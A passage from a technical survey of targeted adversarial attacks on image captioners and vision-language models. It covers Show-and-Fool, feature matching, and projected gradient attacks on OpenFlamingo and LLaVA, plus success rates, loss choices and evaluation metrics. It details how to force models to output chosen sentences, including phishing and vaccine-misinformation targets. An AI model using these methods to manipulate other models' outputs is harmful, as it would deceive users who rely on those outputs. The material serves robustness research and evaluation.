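If $c$ is too small, the caption doesn't reach the target, and if it is too large, the photograph changes more than necessary. Show-and-Fool starts with $c = 1$ and multiplies it by ten until the attack succeeds. It then tries the midpoint between the largest value that failed and the smallest that worked. (The paper swaps "largest" and "smallest".) For example, if 1 fails and 10 works, the next value is 5.5, and if that works too, the one after is 3.25.

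The search tries five values of $c$, with 1,000 Adam steps for each. Chen and colleagues report about 38 seconds per 1,000 steps on one GPU, or about 190 seconds for all five values. Chaturvedi and Garain measured a similar time, 178 seconds per image, when they ran Show-and-Fool on the same type of GPU.

Chen and colleagues attacked Show and Tell with 1,000 photographs from the MSCOCO validation set. They counted an exact-caption attack as successful only if the top caption was identical to the target, and a keyword attack if the caption contained all the keywords. The table gives the results for both losses. The L2 distortion is the square root of the summed squared changes, averaged over the successful images.

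| Target | Hinge loss, success | Hinge loss, L2 | Log-likelihood, success | Log-likelihood, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact caption | 95.8% | 2.213 | 95.4% | 1.858 |
| One keyword | 97.1% | 1.589 | 99.2% | 1.311 |
| Two keywords | 97.5% | 2.363 | 96.9% | 2.023 |
| Three keywords | 96.0% | 2.626 | 95.7% | 2.120 |

These changes are very small. The encoder takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 colour values, so a distortion of 2.213 means a typical change of about 0.004 per value. An ordinary image file stores each value as one of 256 levels, and 0.004 is about half a level. Some of the changes may therefore disappear when the attacker saves the image, so the attack should be tested on the saved file. By comparison, the evolved photographs of Zeng and colleagues changed by up to 25 levels per pixel on average.

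The log-likelihood loss caused less distortion in every row, so the hinge loss had no clear advantage on this undefended captioner.

Surprisingly, two keywords needed slightly more distortion than a complete sentence, even though many sentences contain the two keywords and only one matches the full target. This is possibly because the full target is a caption the model already produces for another photograph, and it gives the search fixed words to feed the decoder. The keyword search also has to find a sentence, so the words it feeds the decoder change during the search.

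### Results on Show, Attend and Tell

Xu and colleagues provide the direct evidence on gradient attacks against Show, Attend and Tell. They also attacked Show and Tell and a captioner trained by self-critical sequence training (SCST), a form of reinforcement learning that rewards captions that score well on a quality measure. Like Show, Attend and Tell, the SCST model receives image features at every word.

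They attacked each captioner 5,000 times, using 1,000 MSCOCO photographs with five target captions each. The targets were again the captioner's own captions for other photographs. Besides exact success, they measured precision and recall. Precision is the share of words in the produced caption that match the target at the same position, and recall is the share of the target's words that the caption reproduces in place. The table shows the results for complete sentences with the log-likelihood and with the structural loss, which compares whole sentences.

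| Captioner | Loss | Success | Precision | Recall | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show, Attend and Tell | Log-likelihood | 99.26% | 99.53% | 99.53% | 4.28 |
| Show, Attend and Tell | Structural | 98.06% | 98.92% | 98.89% | 5.17 |
| SCST | Log-likelihood | 99.20% | 99.56% | 99.56% | 5.20 |
| SCST | Structural | 98.04% | 99.26% | 99.24% | 4.70 |
| Show and Tell | Log-likelihood | 44.04% | 67.58% | 66.35% | 4.60 |
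| Show and Tell | Structural | 49.24% | 74.38% | 73.18% | 1.76 |

Xu and colleagues measure colours from 0 to 1, so their distances must be doubled to compare them with those of Chen and colleagues. The 1.76 in the last row may be a misprint, since the same attack needed 4.55 to 4.93 for partial captions on this model.

With a weight of $\lambda = 0.1$ on the distortion penalty, only 37 of the 5,000 log-likelihood attacks on Show, Attend and Tell failed. Raising the weight to 1 reduced the distortion from 4.28 to 1.69, and 94.02% of attacks still succeeded. With a weight of 10, the distortion fell to 0.75 but the success rate dropped to 41.26%, and with a weight of 100 almost every attack failed.

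Partial captions were harder. When the attacker left one, two or three words of the sentence free, attacks on Show, Attend and Tell using the log-likelihood loss succeeded 91.5%, 75.9% and 56.0% of the time. The structural loss did better with two free words (84.7%) and three (75.3%). But when the attacker fixed only one word besides the opening "a", the log-likelihood loss again did better, with 89.1% success against 85.0%.

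### Whether Show and Tell is harder to fool

Xu and colleagues attribute the low success on Show and Tell to its architecture, in which the path from each word back to the image is longer. Replacing the Inception-v3 encoder with ResNet-101 also lowered the log-likelihood method's success rate on Show and Tell, from 44.04% to 34.28%.

But architecture can't be the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues reached 95.8% on the same type of captioner. Xu and colleagues also ran both groups' losses on the trained copy of Show and Tell that the Show-and-Fool software uses, with the penalty weight fixed at 1. The log-likelihood succeeded in 71.34% of cases, the hinge loss in 65.86%, the sum of the target words' logits in 52.26%, and the structural loss in 49.96%. Using a different copy of the model and different settings therefore changed the log-likelihood result greatly.

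The comparison also put the hinge loss at a disadvantage. Xu and colleagues left its margin at the software's default of 10,000, whereas Chen and colleagues used 1 in their main experiments. With such a large margin, the loss never levels off, so the search keeps optimising words that already rank first. The biggest disadvantage was the fixed weight, which removed the search for $c$ that lets Show-and-Fool accept a larger change when a photograph requires one. Show and Tell may well be somewhat harder to fool than Show, Attend and Tell, but the 44% is mostly due to the search being unable to adapt to each image.

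The architecture seems to affect where the changes appear. Xu, Wu and colleagues report in the *Supplementary Material for Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning* that the changes covered the whole image for Show and Tell but were concentrated in certain areas for the two captioners with attention. In the two examples they examined closely, most of the attention fell on the changed areas. The gradient formula for soft attention predicts this, since the attention weight scales the signal at each position. However, two examples can't establish how strong the relationship is, and the LSTM's memory also carries signals between words with different attention maps.

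### Matching the features of another image

Because images with the same encoder features get the same caption, an attacker can ignore the decoder, pick a photograph whose caption is the target sentence, and optimise another image until the encoder gives it nearly the same features. Chaturvedi and Garain call this attack Mimic and Fool. If $f$ is the encoder and $I_{\text{src}}$ the photograph to imitate, the search minimises

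$$\frac{1}{d}\,\lVert f(I') - f(I_{\text{src}}) \rVert_2^2$$

where $d$ is the number of features: 2,048 for Show and Tell, and 100,352 for Show, Attend and Tell, whose encoder keeps the 14 by 14 grid.

The search starts from a blank image, runs for 1,000 steps and has no penalty for distortion. In tests with 1,000 MSCOCO photographs, the optimised image received exactly the same caption as the photograph in 74.0% of cases on Show and Tell and 81.0% on Show, Attend and Tell. The search took about 25 and 16 seconds per image, respectively.

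The resulting images are noisy, which makes this the closest published experiment to a fooling image for a captioner. Their structural similarity to the imitated photographs, a measure that equals 1 for identical images, averaged below 0.001. Chaturvedi and Garain did not ask people what they saw in the images, so the evidence that the content is unrecognisable is indirect. But the experiment does show that a gradient search can start without a photograph and still produce an image that Show, Attend and Tell captions with exactly the target sentence. The method works only for sentences that the captioner already produces for some photograph.

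In a variant called One Image Many Outputs, the search starts from a fixed photograph of a tray of food and takes fewer, smaller steps, so that the tray stays recognisable. Aafaq, Akhtar and colleagues (2021), in *Controlled Caption Generation for Images Through Adversarial Attacks*, also match features, but they train a second network to produce the change. They choose a class of photographs to attack and one target photograph, and the second network learns a change that moves the features of the attacked photographs towards those of the target. They call the setup a generative adversarial network, but what they call the discriminator is an ordinary pre-trained encoder that supplies the features.

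| Attack | Starting image | Show and Tell, exact caption | Show, Attend and Tell, exact caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mimic and Fool | Blank | 74.0% | 81.0% |
| One Image Many Outputs | One fixed photograph | 56.9% | 50.3% |
| Aafaq and colleagues, smallest change | Photographs of one class | 31.9% | 39.3% |
| Aafaq and colleagues, largest change | Photographs of one class | 64.1% | 66.7% |

Many of the other captions came close to the target, but only by a loose measure. With the largest change, 90.1% of Aafaq and colleagues' captions on Show and Tell and 95.3% on Show, Attend and Tell had a METEOR score above 0.15 against the target. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, the captions of unaltered photographs already scored about 0.2 against unrelated targets.

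Attacks that also use the decoder did better from the same starting photograph. Chaturvedi and Garain ran Show-and-Fool on the tray of food and reached 95.1% on Show and Tell, and the two methods of Xu and colleagues reached 77.1% and 82.1% on Show, Attend and Tell. The changes were also much smaller. The reported signal-to-noise ratios imply that Show-and-Fool typically changed each colour value by about 0.6 levels, compared with about 16 for One Image Many Outputs. This is probably because an attack on the whole captioner can stop as soon as the right words rank first, while feature matching also alters the image to reproduce features that don't affect the caption. Feature matching is fast, however, taking under eight seconds per image from the fixed photograph, and the attacker needs only the encoder.

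Matching features also worked much better than changing the class that the encoder's original classifier assigns. When Chen and colleagues attacked only this class, they fooled the classifier every time, but the attack carried over to the captions in 22.4% of cases with one method and 34.5% with another. This was despite a lenient test, which a caption passed if it contained a single word for the class or for a broader category. Show and Tell's decoder receives features from before the final classification, and these can stay largely unchanged when the class changes.

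Feature matching can work even on an encoder that never gives two images identical features, because the features only need to be similar enough for the next part of the model to treat them alike. Chaturvedi and Garain tried it on i-RevNet, a classifier designed so that its features determine the image exactly. Starting from a photograph of one class, they imitated the features of 100 photographs from other classes. When each colour value could change by at most two levels, 86% of the attacks succeeded, and when the limit was ten levels, all of them did.

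### Adding an image prior

Matching the features of a photograph produces noise instead of the photograph because an encoder discards much of the detail in an image. As a result, a great many images have nearly the same features, and most of them don't look natural. Chaturvedi and Garain point to earlier work on reversing classifiers, which needed an extra penalty on rough images to recover recognisable pictures from the higher layers. Such a preference for natural-looking images is called an image prior.

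In 2017, Anh Nguyen, first author of the fooling experiments on classifiers, and several co-authors introduced Plug and Play Generative Networks (PPGN), which put a strong prior on the image. PPGN optimises the input of an image generator rather than the pixels, so the search can only reach images the generator can produce. If the user plugs in a captioner, its gradient steers the search towards images that make a chosen sentence likely.

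*Semantically Invariant Text-to-Image Generation* (2018) builds on this method. The search starts with 4,096 random numbers, $h$, which a fixed generator turns into an image of 256 by 256 pixels. A fixed captioner compares its caption with the target sentence, and backpropagation carries the error through the captioner and the generator to $h$. Each of the 200 updates has the form

$$h \leftarrow h - \gamma_1 \nabla_h L + \gamma_2 R(h) + \text{noise}$$

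Here $L$ is the caption's error, and $R$ pulls $h$ towards values that the generator can turn into realistic images. (The paper prints a plus sign before the gradient, which would increase the error if taken literally.) The random noise makes the results more varied.

The 2018 method makes two changes to PPGN. It takes smaller steps when the caption already shares many words with the target, so that "the car is red" doesn't cause a large correction when the target is "a red car". It can also average the gradients for several paraphrases of the target. According to the paper, a long sentence contains many words with little visual content, and their gradients can outweigh those of the important words. An attacker who optimises pixels for a long sentence may have the same problem.

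The goal was to draw the sentence, so success meant that people and other models could recognise the content. Eighty people judged whether they could identify an object and how well the image fitted the sentence, on a scale from 1 to 5. PPGN's images averaged 2.34, and the new method's averaged 2.71 with five paraphrases. The inception score, an automatic measure of how clear and varied images look to a classifier, rose from 6.71 to 8.30. The pictures were partly recognisable at best, but the contrast with Mimic and Fool is still clear. Following the gradient of a captioner's error does not necessarily produce a fooling image. Without a prior, the search can settle on noise, while a generator steers it towards a picture that the sentence correctly describes.

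### Vision-language models

Attacks on vision-language models use the same log-likelihood, with the user's prompt as an additional input. Most set a fixed limit $\varepsilon$ on the change to each colour value instead of penalising the total change. A limit of 1/255 allows each value to change by at most one level. A common method is projected gradient descent, which takes a gradient step and then moves every value that has gone past the limit back to it.

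Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, attacked OpenFlamingo, an open model with nine billion parameters. Unlike Chen and colleagues, they wrote their own two target sentences, neither an ordinary caption. They counted an attack as successful if the output contained the whole target. The table gives the success rates after 500 steps on MSCOCO photographs, with no example images in the prompt.

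| Target sentence | Limit of 1/255 | Limit of 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| "Please reset your password" | 51.66% | 100% |
| "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination" | 4.00% | 83.80% |

The first target sentence doesn't describe a picture. A large language model was trained on a far wider range of text than the older captioners, so it seems less limited to sentences that resemble ordinary captions. The second target was harder, which Schlarmann and Hein attribute to its length, but with only two targets, the effect of length can't be separated from that of word choice.

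In a separate test on 100 photographs with a limit of 1/255, the success rate rose from zero after 10 steps to 12% after 100, 56% after 500 and 83% after 5,000. An attack that only tried to spoil the caption needed far fewer steps. Within 10 steps, it lowered the captions' CIDEr score, a measure of overlap with human captions, from about 84 for unaltered photographs to 38.57. A low success rate for a chosen sentence may therefore mean only that the search ended too soon. Schlarmann and Hein limited their main experiments to 500 steps because longer runs took too much computation.

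Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, ran far more steps, 10,000, against LLaVA-1.5-7B, which combines a CLIP image encoder with a language model of seven billion parameters. They used 25 MSCOCO photographs with three target captions each. With the standard encoder, success approached 100% at limits of both 4/255 and 8/255. The attacks largely failed when Malik and colleagues replaced the encoder with one trained on attacked images at large scale and retrained the rest of the model to work with it. This result, like the success of feature matching on the older captioners, suggests that the weakness lies mainly in the encoder.

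The exact rate is uncertain because there were only 75 attacks per setting, but an attacker with gradients can almost certainly make this model produce a chosen caption most of the time. It is less clear how far this applies to the strongest current models, because LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023 and is small by today's standards, and outsiders can't compute gradients for commercial models whose weights are secret. All these experiments started from photographs, so they don't show whether a search from noise would work as well on a vision-language model.

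## Checking that the captioner has been fooled

A search can end with a high score and still fail to fool the captioner. The chosen sentence may become more likely without changing the caption, the captioner may give that sentence to almost any strange image, or the image may actually show what the sentence describes. Five checks help tell these cases apart. The first four need only the captioner, and the last needs people.

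### Normal decoding

The first check is to caption the image as an ordinary user would, with the captioner's usual beam width and without feeding it the target's words. If it returns the target, the search has raised the target's likelihood enough to make it the caption a user would see. When a captioner samples its words at random, a single caption proves little, because a sentence with a likelihood of 0.122, like the optimised one in the earlier example, would appear in about 12 of 100 sampled captions.

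The captioner should also describe the starting image and a few hundred unrelated photographs at the same settings. Captioners often repeat stock sentences, so some of these images may already get the target sentence. If they do, getting it for the optimised image is weaker evidence that the optimisation worked.

### Grey, noise and unrelated images

The decoder's language habits may favour the target whatever the image shows. To measure this, one computes the target's likelihood on control images $I_1, \dots, I_n$ that have nothing to do with it, and subtracts:

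$$G(S) = \log p(S \mid I) - \log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} p(S \mid I_k)$$

The gain $G$ is the part of the log-likelihood that the optimised image accounts for.

These habits can be strong. In one experiment, *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* tested the captioner BLIP on pairs of captions, one true of a photograph and one plausible but false, with noise in place of the photograph. BLIP still gave the true caption the higher likelihood in 71% to 77% of cases, where guessing would give 50%.

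One to three images of noise, with the same average and spread of values as the training images, worked as well for the control as thousands of training photographs. *MASS* (2025), a method for matching images with texts, uses a single black image and averages the log ratio over the words.

Searches for fooling images often start from noise or a black canvas, so here the control also shows how much the search has changed the captioner's output. A captioner might well describe static as "a black and white photo of" something, so a target sentence that begins this way would be a weak test.

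Photographs are also useful controls. Those that really show a dog on a beach indicate how much probability the captioner assigns to the sentence when it is true.

A large gain in a sentence's probability does not by itself show that the captioner has been fooled, because rare sentences start with such low probabilities. A sentence that rises from one in 10²⁰ to one in 10¹⁰ has become ten billion times as likely, but the captioner will almost certainly never produce it.

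### Paraphrases and one-word variants

An image can push the captioner towards a general subject without conveying the whole target sentence. Scoring the target, such as "a dog on a beach", alongside variants with one word changed, such as "a cat on a beach" and "a dog on a sofa", reveals this. If "a cat on a beach" has gained as much as the target, the image conveys the beach but not the dog, and "dog" scores higher than "cat" only because the decoder already favoured that word. If a paraphrase such as "a dog at the seaside" scores higher than the target, the attack has missed the exact wording but may have achieved the meaning.

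The variants have to be plausible sentences, because shuffled words are too easy to beat. Given only noise as the image, BLIP picked the correct word order out of five versions for 98.6% of MSCOCO captions. Plausible variants can still differ in how common they are. *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* gives the example of "people are cooking in a kitchen", which is slightly more likely than "people are posing in a kitchen" before the model is given any image. Comparing the gains $G$ is therefore better than comparing the raw likelihoods.

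### Saving, resizing and compression

The fourth check is to save the image as an ordinary file, reopen it and caption it again. Chen and colleagues report no such test, although rounding to the file's 256 colour levels could undo many of their small changes. If the photograph's own values are whole levels, rounding erases every change smaller than half a level and enlarges changes just above half a level to a full level. The evolutionary loop described earlier rounds each candidate before scoring it, so rounding at this stage does not alter its images.

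Resizing blends neighbouring pixels, and JPEG compression discards fine detail. Both should damage static more than the broad patterns of a CPPN. One can shrink the image slightly and enlarge it again, compress it at several quality settings, and record how often the captioner still produces the target sentence. An image that fails has still fooled the captioner, but only with the exact pixel values that the search produced, which is not enough for an attacker who has to upload the file to a website.

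### What people see

None of these checks rules out the possibility that the image really does show a dog on a beach, in which case the captioner is right. Only human viewers can determine this, and they must not be told the target sentence, because a question like "Do you see a dog?" prompts them to look for one. They should first describe the image in their own words, then choose the best description from five sentences that include the target. If they choose the target much more often than 20% of the time, the rate expected from guessing, the image contains recognisable hints of it, even if nobody mentioned a dog unprompted.

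If only 30 people view the image and none mentions a dog or a beach, the share of all people who would mention either could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. Viewers of a perturbed photograph should also still recognise its original subject. Chen and colleagues describe their changes as imperceptible but report no test with viewers.

### Exact match and word overlap

If the captioner returns something close to the target, whether the attack counts as a success depends on the criterion. Exact match is the strictest, and a caption almost never meets it by accident unless the target is a stock sentence. Aafaq and colleagues consider it inappropriate because two captions can use different words and both be correct. Their objection is fair if the attacker cares about the meaning, but exact match is a suitable measure if the attacker wants a particular sentence.

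Xu and colleagues give partial credit for each word in the right position. An inserted word can lower the score sharply because it shifts every word after it. If the target is "a dog on a beach" and the caption is "a brown dog on a beach", only the first "a" is in place, and the caption scores one out of five.

Overlap scores also count partial matches. BLEU-1 is the share of the caption's words that also occur in the target, with a penalty if the caption is shorter than the target. BLEU-4 combines this share with the corresponding shares for runs of two, three and four words. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that both sentences contain in the same order, with gaps allowed.

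All of these metrics can give a wrong caption a high score. *SPICE* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the first two pairs of captions in the table below. The other two pairs come from failed attacks in Xu and colleagues' supplement. The scores are calculated from the metrics' definitions, ignoring full stops.

| Target | Caption | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A giraffe standing on top of a green field | A young girl standing on top of a tennis court | 0.60 | 0.41 |
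| A shiny metal pot filled with some diced veggies | The pan on the stove has chopped vegetables in it | 0 | 0 |
| A small boat in a lake with a blue sky in the background | A small boat in a lake with a blue sky | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| A baby is laying on a bed with a laptop | A baby is laying on a bed with a laptop and a cord | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The caption about a girl on a tennis court scores 0.60 because it matches the phrase "standing on top of a" and one more article, even though it gets the subject and place wrong. The captions about a pot and a pan describe the same photograph but score zero.

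### Measures of meaning

SPICE, the measure Anderson and colleagues propose, compares the meanings of the captions. It breaks each one into objects, attributes and relations, such as "girl", "girl is young" and "girl on top of court", and calculates how many the two captions share. A relation counts only if every part matches, so the captions about the girl and the giraffe score zero. "Veggies" and "vegetables" count as synonyms, so the second pair gets some credit.

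Across 15 entries to a 2015 captioning competition, plus human captions, SPICE scores had a correlation of 0.88 with the share of captions that people judged at least as good as a human one. METEOR reached 0.53 and BLEU-4 only 0.05. These correlations use averages for whole systems, so they don't show how reliable SPICE is for comparing a single caption with a single target.

SPICE also ignores grammar. *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026) still lists this as a weakness, since a caption can score well by naming the right objects and relations in a broken sentence. Attacked captioners can produce such sentences. One partial caption that Xu and colleagues count as a success was "A small riding on a boat in a bathroom."

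Newer measures compare vectors, like the CLIP distance that Zeng and colleagues used as their fitness function. They can recognise a paraphrase, but CLIP is weak at telling who does what to whom and may confuse "the horse is eating the grass" with "the grass is eating the horse". *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* reports that, in a difficult test of matching captions to images, a CLIP-based score chose correctly for both images of a pair in 31.3% of cases, against 25% by chance. That test compared texts with images, but a distance between two CLIP text vectors may have the same weakness.

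Every similarity score also needs a baseline, the value that captions about different things typically reach. In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, comparing the captions of photographs before and after a strong attack still gave a BLEU-1 of about 0.34 and a METEOR of 0.11.

Aafaq and colleagues define success with three thresholds, the lowest of which, a METEOR score of 0.15, is barely above this floor. The table shows one of their example captions at each threshold for the target "A black and white dog sits next to a bottle on the ground". It also gives the success rates for their largest change to the image.

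| METEOR against the target | Example caption | Show and Tell | Show, Attend and Tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.15 | a dog that is laying down on ground | 90.1% | 95.3% |
| Above 0.20 | a dog looks around while sitting in a room | 81.9% | 86.7% |
| Above 0.25 | a black and white dog sitting in a kitchen | 73.5% | 81.5% |
| Exact match | the target itself | 64.1% | 66.7% |

The choice of criterion matters even more for the smallest change, where success on Show and Tell is 31.9% by exact match and 71.3% at the lowest threshold. All the example captions mention a dog, but none of the inexact ones mentions the bottle. In a separate test on two simpler captioners, captions of attacked images scored between 0.10 and 0.14, apparently against descriptions of the original photographs. If so, a caption can score close to the lowest threshold while describing a different picture.

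### What the failed attacks produced

Chen and colleagues' exact-caption attacks with the hinge loss failed for 4.2% of photographs, but the resulting captions had often moved towards the target. Depending on the weight $c$ on the sentence loss, these captions had an average BLEU-1 between 0.57 and 0.73 and an average METEOR between 0.26 and 0.41. Failed attacks with the log-likelihood loss produced captions that were closer still, with an average BLEU-1 between 0.65 and 0.80 and an average METEOR between 0.36 and 0.51.

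These scores are well above the floor, but the comparison is loose because Chen and colleagues computed them from the captioner's five best captions for each image. If the closest of the five counted most, the scores overstate the attack's success. The BLEU-1 scores for the hinge loss also range roughly from that of the girl on the tennis court (0.60) to that of the boat without its background (0.74), so we can't tell from the averages how many captions had the right subject.

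Larger changes to the photograph did not make these attacks succeed. Between $c = 10$ and $c = 10{,}000$, the average distortion rose from 3.4 to 23.3, while BLEU-1 stayed at about 0.72. The limit on visible change therefore probably did not hold the search back. The search may have got stuck at a sentence similar to the target, as an evolutionary search can.

The failed attacks with three keywords were also partly successful, as their captions contained 1.07 to 1.59 of the keywords on average, depending on $c$. At the largest $c$, every caption had at least one keyword and 58.6% had two. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 29 images. Chen and colleagues excluded words like "the" from the keywords but allowed common nouns and verbs, and they don't report how often captions of unaltered photographs contain a keyword by chance.

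Aafaq and colleagues report that about 90% of their failed captions contained three keywords. This figure is hard to interpret, because a keyword had to be one of a classifier's top three labels and also appear in the target caption, and few captions can contain all three labels.

Xu and colleagues show four failures in their supplement, all on Show, Attend and Tell, which are more useful than the averages for understanding why attacks fail. The boat caption stopped too early and the laptop caption ran on too long. Xu and colleagues explain both errors by how freely such phrases attach to a sentence in ordinary language. Both captions had the main content right and only the ending wrong, so an attacker who cared only about the meaning would count the laptop caption as a success, and perhaps the boat caption too.

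The other two were partial captions, and common word combinations kept the captioner from matching them. For "A _ of people playing _ game of soccer", the captioner filled the second gap with "soccer", because "playing soccer" is a frequent phrase. "Game of soccer" hardly ever follows that phrase, and the captioner produced "A small of people playing soccer in a field." In the last example, the attack fixed "is" and "in" with one free word between them. The captioner filled the gap with "holding", after which "a" is a more natural next word than "in", and produced "A man is holding a brothers in his hand."

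## How fooling a captioner differs from fooling a classifier

A captioner chooses its caption one word at a time, so an attack can fail because a word is wrong or because the caption ends too early or runs on too long. A classifier outputs a single label from a fixed list, which either matches the target or doesn't. Someone attacking a captioner therefore has more to get right, but each word also affects the next, which sometimes helps the attacker.

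### An open set of answers

AlexNet has 1,000 labels, and none of them means "static" or "nothing in particular". When an image shows nothing recognisable, every label is wrong, but their probabilities still add up to one, so the target label only has to be more probable than the other wrong labels. A captioner's probabilities also add up to one, but they are spread over all possible sentences, including some that are true of a fooling image. For example, "Coloured dots on a black background" would be a fair description of a SPOOF image. The target sentence may therefore have to be more probable than a correct description.

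How much this protects a captioner depends on how common such descriptions are in its training data. The older captioners learned from captions of everyday photographs, where such descriptions must be rare. A vision-language model has learned from much more varied text and may be more likely to describe static as static, but this is a guess.

### Earlier words and language habits

A classifier computes all its logits from the image at once, whereas in a captioner the odds of each word also depend on the words before it. One target that Chen and colleagues used was "A man riding a wave on top of a surfboard." After "A man riding a wave on top of a", hardly any word but "surfboard" fits, so the attacker mainly has to alter the image to make "man", "riding" and "wave" likely. The same dependence makes the attack harder when the target departs from a common phrase, as it did with "playing soccer"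 in the failed attack by Xu and colleagues.

Bayes' rule separates the part played by language from the part played by the image:

$$\log p(S \mid I) = \log p(S) + \log \frac{p(I \mid S)}{p(I)}$$

The first term measures how common the sentence is overall. The second compares the image's probability among images with that caption to its probability among all images. The same formula holds for a classifier, but the first term can differ by many powers of ten between sentences. It varies little between ImageNet labels because a typical class has about 1,300 training photographs.

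The decoder can also add content that the attacker didn't choose. When Chen and colleagues changed the caption of an elephant photograph to "A black and white photo of a group of people", the captioner's third-ranked caption was "A black and white photo of a black and white horse". Neither the target nor the original photograph's captions mention a horse, so it presumably came from the decoder's tendency to continue that stock opening in certain ways.

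### Why one sentence rarely gets 99%

After the attack on the stop sign image, the captioner's second choice of caption had the teddy bear "sitting" on the bed instead of "laying" on it, and its third choice described the bear as "large". All three captions describe the same scene, but the captioner divides probability among them.

Suppose a captioner assigns all its probability to sentences that describe a brown teddy bear on a bed, and only the wording varies. It assigns 0.7 to "brown" over "large brown", 0.6 to "laying" over "sitting", 0.6 to "on top of" over "on", and 0.9 to "a bed" over "the bed". The most likely sentence then has a probability of 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 0.23, and the other 15 wordings share the remaining 0.77. A classifier with one label for "teddy bear" would assign all of this probability to that label.

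An attacker can try to suppress the other wordings, but this can work only as far as the image affects the choice between them. Features that support "laying" probably support "sitting" almost as well, and few features distinguish "a bed" from "the bed". The dog breeds in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments competed in a similar way. The problem is more general for sentences, because people describe the same photograph in different words and the decoder learns from all of them.

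A ten-word sentence reaches a likelihood of 99% only if its words and the stop word have an average probability of 99.9%. If the average is 90%, the likelihood is 31%. A captioner can therefore be thoroughly wrong about an image while giving its top caption a modest probability. The success rates above 95% in the gradient attacks measure how often the target was the top caption, not how probable it was.

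### Whether captioners are "strictly harder" to attack

Chen and colleagues claim that attacking a captioner is "strictly harder" than attacking a classifier. One of their two reasons is that researchers had studied attacks on recurrent networks much less, but that doesn't make the task itself harder.

The main reason given for captioners being harder to fool is the number of possible outputs. If every caption counts as a class, there can be more classes than training images, and the target caption is a tiny fraction of the search space. The 8,857-word dictionary allows about 3 × 10³⁹ ten-word sequences. Difficulty cannot rise in proportion to this number, because attacks do succeed.

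But the attacker doesn't have to search through the captions one by one. A sentence of $N$ words requires $N$ correct next-word choices plus the stop word, and the loss has a separate term for each to guide the optimisation. The difficulty therefore grows more like the logarithm of the number of sentences. In the earlier comparison, the starting loss was 6.9 for one of 1,000 classes and about 21 or more for a ten-word caption, so the caption's loss is at least three times as high, which is far less than 10³⁹ times.

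Needing every choice to be right lowers the chance of success. If each of 11 choices succeeded 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole sentence would succeed only about 90% of the time. In practice the choices aren't independent, since a correct start makes the rest of a stock caption easier to get right.

The measured gap in success rates is small. Chen and colleagues obtained the exact target caption for 95.8% of photographs, while their attacks on a classifier always succeeded. But the targets were captions that the model already produced for other photographs, and the failed attempts at passive sentences and relative clauses suggest that unfamiliar targets are harder. A classifier has no real equivalent of an unfamiliar target, because its training set includes images for every label.

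The claim that a captioner is harder to fool than a classifier is plausible for unusual sentences but largely untested for stock captions. Calling it strictly harder goes too far, because an attacker who only needs the word "dog" in a caption may well have an easier task than one who needs a classifier to choose one breed of spaniel over another. A fair comparison would use the same encoder, photographs and limit on visible change for both tasks.

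### From a changed label to a changed caption

Chen and colleagues supported their claim with the experiment in which they attacked only the class label, but that experiment measured something other than what they claimed. They took 800 ImageNet photographs that the classifier Inception-v3 labelled correctly and gave each a random target label. Both the original and target labels had to share at least one word with the vocabulary of Show and Tell, whose encoder is also an Inception-v3 network.

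Chen and colleagues changed the photographs with two standard attacks on classifiers. Carlini and Wagner's attack minimises a weighted sum of the change to the image and a hinge loss on the logits. The iterative gradient sign method takes many small steps, each moving every colour value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. Both attacks produced the target label every time. They then captioned the changed photographs with Show and Tell.

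A caption passed if it contained any word for the target label or for a broader category up to five levels above it. For example, if the target was "broccoli", "vegetable" or "food" was enough. Most captions still failed. The table compares the success rates with those of attacks on other parts of the same type of captioner.

| What the attack optimises | Test for the caption | Success | L2 distortion |
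|---|---|---|---|
| Class label (Carlini and Wagner) | Any related word | 22.4% | 2.870 |
| Class label (gradient sign) | Any related word | 34.5% | 15.596 |
| Encoder features (Aafaq and colleagues) | Exact caption | 64.1% | 6.555 |
| Target sentence (Chen and colleagues, hinge loss) | Exact caption | 95.8% | 2.213 |

The reason lies in how the classifier uses its features. Its last layer computes the logit of class $k$ as a weighted sum of the 2,048 features in $v$, so $z_k = w_k \cdot v + b_k$. If the attack changes the features by $\Delta v$, the target's lead over the original class changes by

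$$(w_{\text{target}} - w_{\text{original}}) \cdot \Delta v$$

Only the part of $\Delta v$ along this direction contributes to the lead. Other classes add similar conditions, but the attack can still change the label while leaving most of the information in the features intact. The decoder applies its own weights to the same kind of features, and may still recover the original object from them. Carlini and Wagner's attack required a lead of 10 logits, which makes the target label about 22,000 times as probable as any other, but most captions still didn't match that label.

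The experiment therefore shows that a changed label doesn't reliably carry over to the caption. Attacking the encoder can still work, because an attacker can aim at the features instead of the label. Aafaq and colleagues did this and reached a 64.1% success rate under a much stricter test. (Their comparison with Chen and colleagues gives 66.7%, but that is their success rate on Show, Attend and Tell.) They nevertheless read the comparison as confirming that captioners are inherently harder to attack. The simpler explanation that the label was the wrong thing to optimise fits it at least as well.

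The 22.4% and 34.5% are hard to interpret precisely for two reasons. First, Chen and colleagues mention that training had altered the weights of the captioners' encoders. If they attacked the original classifier, they optimised the images on a slightly different network from the one that wrote the captions, which would lower the rates. Second, they don't report how often an unaltered photograph would pass such a lenient test by chance, and chance passes would raise the rates.

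### Modelling the image as well as the label

Nguyen and colleagues' main explanation for fooling images would also apply to captioners. Their classifiers are discriminative models, which learn only $p(y \mid X)$, the probability of a label $y$ given an image $X$. Such a model divides the space of all images into one region per class, and a region can be far larger than the part that real photographs of the class occupy. The model assigns high confidence to an image deep inside a region even if the image looks nothing like those photographs.

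A generative model in their sense learns the joint density $p(y, X)$, which describes labels and images together. Adding it up over the labels gives the density of the image itself:

$$p(X) = \sum_y p(y, X)$$

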